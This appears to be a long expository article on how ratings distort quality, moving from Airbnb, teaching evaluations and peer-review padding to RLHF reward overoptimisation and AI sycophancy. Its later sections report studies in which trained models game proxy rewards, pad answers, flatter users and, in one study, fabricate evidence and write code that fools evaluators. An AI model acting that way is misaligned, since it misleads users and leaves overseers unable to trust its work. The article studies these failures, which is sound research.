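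Airbnb may have a similar reason. In *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, Decker (2022) notes that over 71% of its US listings displayed five stars in 2019. He estimates that giving every adequate listing the same top rating increases Airbnb's profits, because customers then consider more listings.

Sellers can also raise their ratings by lowering their prices. *Harvesting Ratings* (Johnen and Ng, 2024) models a market in which customers leave a good rating only if the product's value exceeds its price by more than the effort of rating it. Later customers see the rating but not the price earlier customers paid. A seller with a poor product can therefore offer a bargain at first, collect good ratings and then charge more.

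Suppose half of sellers have a product worth 10 to customers, the rest have one worth 6, and rating a product takes effort worth 1. In the model's solution, about 23% of the poor sellers first charge 5, which earns them a good rating, and then raise the price to 9.26. The others first charge 8.26, as the good sellers do, but get no good rating and must drop to 6. Both strategies earn 14.26 in total, so no poor seller gains by switching.

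If the site halves the effort of rating, poor sellers can earn a good rating with a smaller discount, and the share who do so rises to about 36%. Making rating easier can therefore produce more ratings that are less informative about quality. Customers don't necessarily lose, because early customers pay less. Johnen and Ng show that customers as a group are better off when ratings are only partly informative.

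Johnen and Ng cite an eBay experiment by Cabral and Li in which paying buyers $1 for any rating, good or bad, cut negative ratings by 22%. Airbnb's coupons, by contrast, brought in more criticism. This may be because a discount from a seller feels like a favour to return, while a coupon from Airbnb gives a guest no reason to be grateful to the host.

### Teachers who grade the students who rate them

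University teachers have a reason to mark generously, because students may give them better ratings in return and many universities use those ratings in decisions about promotion. Universities can keep the ratings from teachers until they have submitted final grades, so that teachers can't retaliate by lowering grades. But students already have a good idea of their grades from earlier marks, so generous marking can still lead to better ratings.

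Checking whether highly rated teachers teach better is hard because keen students may choose popular teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided this problem by using data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random. Students then took compulsory follow-on courses, so their later marks could show how much they had learned.

Student ratings predicted achievement in the current course but were poor predictors of achievement in later ones. In mathematics, students whose professors got good results in the introductory course did significantly worse in related courses afterwards. Students of higher-ranked, more experienced professors did worse at first but better later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* concludes that the professors who are best at raising current marks teach in ways that please students but harm their later work.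 Perhaps they concentrate on what the exam will cover, while others spend time on ideas that students need only later.

One of the main arguments for student ratings comes from courses in which different teachers teach separate sections and all the students take the same exam. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43 between a section's rating of its teacher and its exam results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez weakened this argument in a 2017 meta-analysis that traced the high correlation largely to small studies. When a study covers few sections, a large correlation can easily arise by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish it than a small one. After allowing for this, Uttl and colleagues concluded that ratings explained at most 1% of the variation in learning.

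Defenders of student ratings, such as the educational psychologist Herbert Marsh, reply that teaching has several dimensions, including organisation and rapport, that no single measure can capture. This is a fair objection to judging ratings by exam results alone. Students are also well placed to report whether a teacher was clear or returned work on time. But this defence supports using ratings to help teachers improve more than using an average score to decide promotions. Carrell and West's results show that ratings carry some information about learning in the current course, but that learning may not last.

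Wellesley College in Massachusetts required most courses to keep their average grade at or below B+. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana reported in 2014 that departments with high grades complied, mainly by giving fewer of the very top grades. These departments then lost enrolments and received lower student ratings, compared with departments that already graded strictly. The policy also widened racial gaps in grades.

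The lower ratings don't prove that students were punishing their teachers, since stricter grading may have made courses less pleasant in other ways. But a college that capped grades and rewarded high ratings would penalise teachers for following its own rule.

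## Length and thoroughness taken for good criticism

Researchers can check a student's rating of a teacher against what the student later learns. A rating of a referee's report is harder to check because the rater would need to know the paper's actual faults, which the referee was supposed to find. So organisers usually judge a review by asking someone for an opinion of it and treating the answer as a measurement.

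A lot depends on these opinions, as Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues point out in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). Journals and conferences use them to choose referees for awards, such as the "Top Reviewers" of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. When the European Science Foundation surveyed 30 research funders, over 60% said they rated every review as standard practice. Some funders discard reviews that rate badly and keep a note about the referee. Researchers who test changes to peer review, such as training for referees, use the same kind of rating to judge whether the changes work.

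To find out how reliable the ratings are, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 7,740 volunteers from NeurIPS 2022, who completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Some had written the paper under review, some had refereed it, and some were its meta-reviewers, who oversee the referees. The rest were outside referees and meta-reviewers, who had worked only on other papers. For each review, volunteers gave an overall mark from 1 to 7 and rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed that it showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its judgements and gave constructive feedback.

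### Ten reviews with and without padding

Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each that added nothing. They turned the headings of the review form into opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections, spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the paper's abstract. This raised the mean length from 268 words to 755. They then gave each of 458 outsiders one of the papers and a randomly chosen version of its review.

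The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. If you pick one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version has the higher rating about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The gain was 0.58 points among ordinary referees and 0.39 among meta-reviewers. The meta-reviewer figure is rough because it comes from only 124 people, but it matters more in practice because conferences often rely on meta-reviewers to choose the best referees.

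Coverage rose most, by 0.83 points on its five-point scale, understandably, because a form with plenty of text in every box looks complete. Constructiveness rose by 0.37, although a copied abstract gives authors nothing to act on. Support for judgements rose by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25, perhaps because restating the abstract makes the referee seem to have understood the paper. The extra text probably didn't help outsiders who were new to the paper, because they already had the paper and its abstract.

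Whether 0.56 points is a lot depends on how much reviews differ. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that divides each rating into the quality of the review, the general leniency of the evaluator and a remainder specific to that rating. In the model, quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so the padding raised ratings by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average review above roughly 77% of the others.

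The trial used only ten reviews, all fairly short before padding. Padding a review that already runs to 1,500 words might raise its marks less, or even annoy readers. The evaluators also knew they were in an experiment and that nothing depended on their marks. They might read more carefully when choosing an award winner, though referees would then have more reason to pad.

### What authors think of a rejection

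Authors are appealing judges of their paper's reviews because they know the paper better than anyone, but they also want it accepted. Several earlier studies had found that authors prefer favourable reviews, but couldn't rule out that those reviews really were better.

Goldberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing pairs of reviews that the same author had rated for the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept a pair only if the longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. Each review also had to have ratings from at least two people other than the authors, and the average of those ratings could differ by no more than a point between the two reviews. This left 418 pairs. Authors gave the accepting reviews 4.65 on average and the rejecting ones 3.24.

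| Criterion | Gain from padding | Authors' penalty for recommending rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Support for judgements (−2 to 2) | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.37 | 1.15 |

Most of the 1.4 points is probably bias. The matching is good but not perfect, because two reviews within a point of each other may still differ somewhat in quality. Authors may also notice mistakes in a hostile review that other readers miss, but they should be equally able to notice mistakes in a friendly one. Among everyone except authors, Goldberg and colleagues saw no strong link between a review's verdict and its rating.

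The authors had nothing to gain from these ratings, which could not affect their papers or the referees. If a conference rewards referees for pleasing authors, referees who recommend rejection can therefore expect to lose rewards even when no author is trying to retaliate. Hiding the ratings until everyone has submitted, as Airbnb does, wouldn't help. A conference could ask other people to rate the reviews, or statistically correct the authors' ratings for the verdict. Wang and colleagues published an algorithm for such corrections in 2021.

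### How far evaluators agree

Ratings from people without a stake in the paper avoid this bias, but they are noisy. Goldberg and colleagues looked at pairs of evaluators who had rated the same two reviews. Ignoring ties, the evaluators ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with the 50% expected if they had rated at random. Differences in leniency between evaluators don't affect these figures.

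Referees disagree about papers at a similar rate, about 25% to 30% at NeurIPS 2016. But leniency varies more among people rating reviews than it did among people rating papers at NeurIPS 2014. The fitted model implies that two outsiders' ratings of the same review would correlate at about 0.34, well below the 0.52 for two supervisors rating the same employee. An award based on one outsider's rating of a review therefore depends largely on chance.

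Averaging several ratings reduces the noise in individual ratings but doesn't remove a preference that evaluators share. If most of them like long reviews, the model treats the resulting high marks as quality, and better agreement could even mean that all the evaluators are judging by length.

The ratings still have some value. In an older study at a medical journal, researchers sent referees a fictitious manuscript with planted faults. Editors tended to rate a review higher when the referee had found more of the faults, though the link was only moderate.

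### Longer reports and later citations

Some evidence suggests that long reviews are better. Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, studied reports that referees had recorded on Publons, a website where researchers get credit for reviewing. Using one report for each of 58,093 published papers, they tested whether papers with longer reports later received more citations, controlling for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, open access, funding and the number of countries involved.

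For reports under 200 words, length made no difference to citations. For reports of 200 to 3,000 words, or 500 to 3,000 in some versions of the analysis, eight of nine statistical models linked longer reports to more citations, two of them only weakly. In the four models that predict citation counts directly, papers with reports twice as long had 3% to 19% more citations, while papers in journals with twice the impact factor had 87% to 97% more. Maddi and Miotti conclude that reviewers who write longer reports ask for more changes and that these changes improve papers.

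Their data can't establish this. Referees choose which reports to record on Publons, and may prefer those they are proud of. They may also write more about papers that interest them, and such papers would probably attract citations whatever the referee said. All the papers in the sample were accepted, so it includes no reports that kept a bad paper out.

Citations are themselves a proxy. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, note that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on how popular a topic is and how well the authors advertise. Researchers also cite papers to disagree with them. Even if a referee's comments raise a paper's citations, they may do so by making the paper clearer or more exciting without making it sounder.

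Even if Maddi and Miotti are right, their result doesn't conflict with the padding trial. As long as nobody rewards length, a longer report usually contains more comments, whereas Goldberg and colleagues added words but no comments.

Suppose that careful referees write 600 words and hasty ones 268. An editor who privately notes which reports are longest will find the careful referees. If the editor announces a prize for the best-rated reports, a hasty referee can add 487 words of filler, as in the trial, and overtake the careful ones in a few minutes. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, but it can happen even if the editor never looks at length, as long as length impresses the people giving the ratings.

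### AI feedback for referees

The same problem makes it hard to interpret the largest experiment on improving reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that reads a paper and a review of it, then suggests how the referee could improve the review. They tested it at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, which received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers.

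The system checks reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. It doesn't propose new criticisms. It uses five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Two copies draft suggestions, a third merges them, a fourth removes mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth puts the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then block feedback that, for instance, merely repeats what the referee wrote. Referees received the feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews and were free to ignore it. Only the referee and the conference's chairs could see it.

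Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the reviews in the feedback group, usually three or four suggestions each. It rated most of the others as good enough already.

Referees revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Because referees chose whether to revise, the average across each whole group is a fairer measure of the system's effect. That average was 21 extra words with feedback and 7 without. Another language model compared the suggestions with the revisions and estimated that referees had adopted 12,222 suggestions.

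Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from those whose referees had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Zou and Thakkar don't mention this selection in their summary on the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, and write that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases. But referees adopted at least one suggestion in only 23.6% of the reviews that received any. Even if judges had preferred 89% of those revisions, only about 21% of the reviews that received feedback would have improved.

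### How much of the preference was length

Raters who weren't told which version was the revision could still see which one was longer. Thakkar and colleagues cite the padding trial as a reason to let language models help evaluate reviews, because people are so susceptible to length. But they don't adjust for length in their main analysis, which reports the 89%. The blog summary presents the extra 80 words as a sign of "more detailed reviews". In a later summary of their own study, Goldberg and colleagues list Thakkar and colleagues' experiment among the work their result is relevant to, and warn that length bias can distort findings about how well language models perform.

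The size of the distortion is hard to estimate. In the padding trial, 487 extra words raised the score by 0.56 points. If the gain is proportional to the number of words, 80 words would add about 0.09 points, which seems too little to produce such a one-sided result. However, each evaluator in that trial saw only one version. When people compare two nearly identical reviews side by side, even a slight preference for length could decide many of the comparisons.

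Two of the revisions that Thakkar and colleagues print show why a higher word count doesn't prove that a review has improved. One referee had objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the referee added new and useful information by citing two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption and suggesting how the authors could do the same. Another referee had complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise. The referee kept the complaint and pasted in both questions word for word. The comment became longer and perhaps friendlier, but the authors could probably have guessed the added questions from the original.

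A simple check would be to also give judges the original review with about 80 words of filler added. If they preferred the real revision to the padded review almost as often as to the original, length would explain little of the 89%. Thakkar and colleagues could also have reported the preference separately for revisions that hardly changed the review's length.

The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on two judges' taste. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the review was in the feedback group, and referees' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Because the groups were randomised, the feedback probably caused these differences. But treating longer replies as greater engagement again uses word count as a proxy, and a longer review may need a longer reply whether or not it is better. Outcomes not based on word count differed little between the groups. During the discussion with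 authors, 31.7% of referees who received feedback changed a score, compared with 30.6% of those who didn't. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. These results don't necessarily mean the system failed, since it was meant to make criticism clearer, not to change verdicts.

A more recent trial, Kim, Deng and colleagues' *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), did examine length. It randomly assigned some of the referees and papers at ICML 2026, also a machine-learning conference, to one of two rules. One rule banned language models. The other let referees use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. The looser rule made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer, and the people overseeing the reviews rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.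 The added length partly explained the higher ratings. Papers' scores and decisions hardly changed.

This confirms that a small rise in rated quality can come with a small rise in length, but it doesn't show whether the added words were useful or filler. The trial also isn't a clean comparison of referees who used AI with referees who didn't, because many broke the rules they were given. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using one in a way it forbade.

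### Measuring what a review contains

If people reward padding when they rate a review as a whole, it may be better to measure specific features of the text. Lu, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2025), in *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews*, propose labelling what each sentence of a review is about, at several levels of detail. The labels show that a review discussing missing citations on a particular method is more specific than one that only mentions "related work". Human checkers agreed with 91% of the labels a language model assigned.

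Kuznetsov and colleagues score three qualities that they think authors and editors need. Each has one measure that uses a large language model and one that takes less computation.

| Quality | Measure using a large language model | Cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness: how much the review contains | Number of separate points | Length |
| Actionability: whether authors can act on it | How clearly each criticism implies a change | Number of requests |
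| Grounding: whether it refers to the actual paper | How precisely each criticism identifies a part of the paper | Number of references to sections, figures, pages and so on |

They rescaled the six measures and averaged them into one score. To validate it, they used 100 reviews that people had already rated for another project, and found a correlation of 0.6 between the score and the overall human rating. They then wrote clearer instructions and had three specialists re-rate 30 of the reviews. The score's correlations with the three specialists' ratings were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Across all 100 reviews, most of which only one specialist had re-rated, the correlation was 0.5.

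Kuznetsov and colleagues applied the score to samples of up to 1,000 reviews a year from ICLR since 2018, NeurIPS since 2021 and a reviewing service for language research. Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst tenth of reviews declined consistently, although many researchers believe that reviewing is getting worse as submissions multiply. Scores at ICLR rose slightly in 2025. The feedback experiment that year is unlikely to be the main reason, because referees revised only about 11% of all reviews after receiving the system's suggestions.

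One explanation for the common belief is that there are more bad reviews to complain about as conferences grow, even if their share stays constant. The ICLR data contain about 2,800 reviews for 2018 and 34,900 for 2025. If one in ten is bad, the number of bad reviews rose from 280 to 3,490. The data may also miss a real decline, either because NeurIPS and the language service publish mostly reviews of accepted papers, which may be better than average, or because quality has fallen in some respect that the six measures don't capture.

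The score is only partly protected against padding. Length is one of its six components, and a referee can raise the number of points, requests and references by adding trivial ones. Actionability and grounding are harder to inflate because they are averages over the criticisms, so copying in the abstract doesn't change them and adding a vague complaint lowers them. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people could game the score and say that it isn't meant for detecting bad reviews. Length is still often informative, as the extremes of their sample show. The highest-scoring review ran to ten pages, and the authors offered the referee co-authorship. The lowest-scoring review consisted only of the words "I will add it tomorrow", and the referee never added anything more.

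### A measure tested on padded reviews

In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a review supports its claims, and then tested the measure on padding. Their method looks for evidence for each claim in a review. A language model then writes out the *warrant*, the unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. If a referee claims that a study's conclusion doesn't follow and gives as evidence that its schools had volunteered, the warrant might be that schools which volunteer often differ from those that don't. A second model rates how plausible the warrant is. The *warrant rate* is the average of these ratings, counting claims without evidence as zero. WarrantScore is the warrant rate multiplied by the number of words in the review.

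Multiplying by length rewards padding. Mori and colleagues took 1,000 reviews and added to each a summary of itself, which raised the mean length from 337 words to 572. The table shows how this changed several measures, and how well each measure correlates with human ratings of how well reviews support their claims (50 reviews) and how objective they are (509 reviews).

| Measure | Correlation with ratings of support | Correlation with ratings of objectivity | Mean before padding | Mean after padding |
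|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.77 | 0.33 | 337 | 572 |
| Share of claims with evidence | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Warrant rate | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| WarrantScore | 0.82 | 0.27 | 105 | 175 |
| Model trained on human ratings | – | 0.49 | 1.68 | 1.05 |

WarrantScore agrees best with the ratings of support, but a plain word count does nearly as well on support and better on objectivity. The warrant rate hardly responds to padding but agrees less well with human ratings. One would expect this if the human ratings reward length. In that case, a measure that ignores padding will agree with them less well than one that rewards it, so a high correlation with those ratings is weak evidence that a measure is sound. The same applies to the correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 that Kuznetsov and colleagues report. AI models trained to predict human approval also learn to score longer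 text higher.

Mori and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't rely on human ratings. They compared 500 reviews that a language model had classed as adequate with 500 it had classed as deficient. The warrant rate averaged 0.28 for adequate reviews and 0.23 for deficient ones. The share of claims with evidence didn't distinguish the two groups, and the model trained on human ratings gave the deficient reviews higher scores. The warrant rate was the only measure they tried that both rated the adequate reviews higher and didn't change significantly under padding, by the strict threshold they had set. Padding still raised it by about a fifth of the gap between adequate and deficient reviews.

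That is encouraging but modest. The gap is small compared with the variation among reviews, and the labels come from a language model that was given neither the paper's title nor its abstract. It is also unclear how much the plausibility ratings contribute. When Mori and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the correlation with ratings of support fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, though for objectivity it fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

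A referee can also raise the warrant rate by leaving claims out, because it is an average over claims. Suppose a review makes two criticisms, one about a mislabelled graph with a warrant rated 1, and one about the choice of schools with a warrant rated 0.5. Deleting the second criticism raises the warrant rate from 0.75 to 1. A referee rewarded on this measure would gain nothing by padding the review, but could gain by withholding the criticism that matters most.

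## AI models trained on human approval

An AI model can learn which habits earn good ratings much faster than a referee, who may need years, because its developers adjust it thousands of times towards whatever scores highly on a measure. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train AI assistants, that measure is a prediction of human approval.

### From comparisons to a trained model

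Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a reward model on them. It gives each answer a score r, and the *Bradley–Terry formula* turns two scores into a predicted choice:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/β)).

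Here β measures how inconsistent the raters are. If β is 1, an answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made.

The formula uses the raters' choices but not their reasons. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 points higher.

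Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the model learns from its own changing output, so it can drift towards answers unlike any that the raters compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

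E[r] is the average score of the trained model π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and is zero if nothing has changed. If π always gives an answer that π₀ gave half the time, KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

The three parties in a review change places during this process:

| Stage | Critic | Recipient | Decision-maker | What stands in for quality |
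|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Human rater | Starting model | Developer | The rater's choice |
| Training | Reward model | Model in training | Developer, through the training program | A prediction of the rater's choice |
| Commenting on a user's essay | Trained model | User | User, who decides what to revise | The user's satisfaction |

In the last row, the user may also rate the model's comments, and the developer may use those ratings in the next round of training. Some conferences likewise ask authors to rate their referees.

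### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Suppose a student asks a model for comments on an essay. The starting model gives useful criticism 49% of the time, vague comments 49% of the time and extravagant praise 2% of the time. The quality of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. These figures come from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which doesn't say what the three answers are. If the reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for extravagant praise, the answers score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

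The objective has an exact solution, in which the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/λ). The table shows what happens as the developer weakens the penalty.

| λ | Useful criticism | Vague comments | Extravagant praise | KL | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
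| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague comments with useful criticism, but later it replaces that criticism with praise. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't know when to stop. Training past the point where quality peaks is called *overoptimisation*.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, in which a model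 writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They checked the results with the gold model.

If d is the square root of KL, these curves fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

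Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score for the same amount of drift, although this may depend on the training settings. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, so the proxies' errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the answers.

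More recent work adds the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given request. Drifting much further than log M therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Extra data also helps slowly. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. Experiments over that range fitted the square root of log M very well and a straight line badly, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well. Here too, a large reward model stood in for people.

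True reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is off by the same amount for every answer still picks the best one, and cites work from 2025 in which true reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that mistakes about the best answers matter most. If a proxy ranks the best answers in reverse, results may look acceptable after a little training and then collapse. Mistakes about the worst answers matter much less, because training soon makes those answers rare.

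Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

### Longer answers

Human judges favour padded reviews, and models trained on human choices learn to pad. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found across three datasets that RLHF relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. The finding cast doubt on earlier reports of improvement, because evaluators who like longer answers would prefer the trained model even if its answers were no more useful.

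Evaluators can correct for a preference for longer answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a new model wins 58% of comparisons with an old one, but its answers are longer, and the extra length alone would win 60%. Subtracting the 0.41 log-odds points for length leaves the new model with an expected 48% of wins at equal length. AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of language models, has offered a similar correction since 2024. But if the longer answers contain extra information that readers need, the correction penalises a real improvement.

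Correcting for length during training doesn't remove the problem either. In the work on methods without a reward model, a length correction didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A model that can't win approval by writing more can still win it in other ways, such as agreeing with the user.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a proxy score. On 320 test questions, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. But 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A client without legal training would probably have found the later answers more impressive.

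### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. It includes softening, which is hard to define for a model because researchers can't easily find out what the model "really" thinks of an essay. But they can ask for feedback on the same essay twice, changing only what the user says about it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how a user's remarks affect the feedback that five AI assistants give on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They asked for comments first without giving an opinion, then with a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the poem". The feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.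 The assistants were therefore following the user's opinion rather than being lenient with everyone.

The assistants also gave way under very mild pressure. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five models are now old. The test is also ambiguous, because it can be reasonable to reconsider when someone objects. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one is a clearer failure.

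Sycophancy can stop short of complete agreement. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it. A test that records only whether a model agrees would miss this shift, just as a conference that records only acceptances would miss the difference between review scores of 3 and 5.

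Measurements still find a lot of sycophancy, though the amount varies with the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three small open models sided with the user's stated opinions 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers across ten models. It also warns that small changes to a test's wording, such as phrasing the user's view as a question, can change the result substantially. A developer could therefore appear to reduce sycophancy by changing the test.

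### How much of this comes from human approval

One explanation for sycophancy is that raters like it. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset used to train assistants and labelled how each pair of answers differed on 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

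In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets. They scored answers on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and counted leaving out a relevant concern as leaning towards the user. In the dataset with the largest effect, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right, as they should, but on one open platform they also clearly favoured it when users made invalid moral claims.

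Yang and colleagues tested their three models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, the models learned to imitate example answers, and by the end of that stage they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On one test of social advice, one model's score rose from 41% to 77% during the imitation stage and then fell to 74%.

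This is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger AI models wrote many of the example answers, and their developers had already trained them on preferences. The small models may therefore have learned a tendency to agree that originally came from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't test it, because the larger models' training data isn't public. They also found that the answers raters preferred were, on average, more sycophantic by an internal measure than the ones raters rejected.

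Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions may therefore become a worse critic of that user's work.

### Approval without correctness

A model can also win people's approval without agreeing with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known right answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

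One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a second wrote computer programs. The researchers trained the first with reward models built from human judgements. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the second for passing two simple tests, which was close to how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

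| | Question answering, general reward | Question answering, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong work accepted | 23.5 points | 24.1 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. When answering questions, the trained models made up evidence or picked it selectively, and gave consistent but untrue arguments. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, but still failed when tested more thoroughly.

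The evaluators' judgement in this experiment became less accurate because training had selected for mistakes they couldn't see, not because they wanted to be lenient. They didn't know which version had produced an answer, and they gained nothing by pleasing the model. More time or better tools might well have helped them, and the models were small by today's standards. A newer model would get more of these tasks right, but the same problem could return on tasks that are hard for both the model and the people checking it.

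### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update a few days later because it had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

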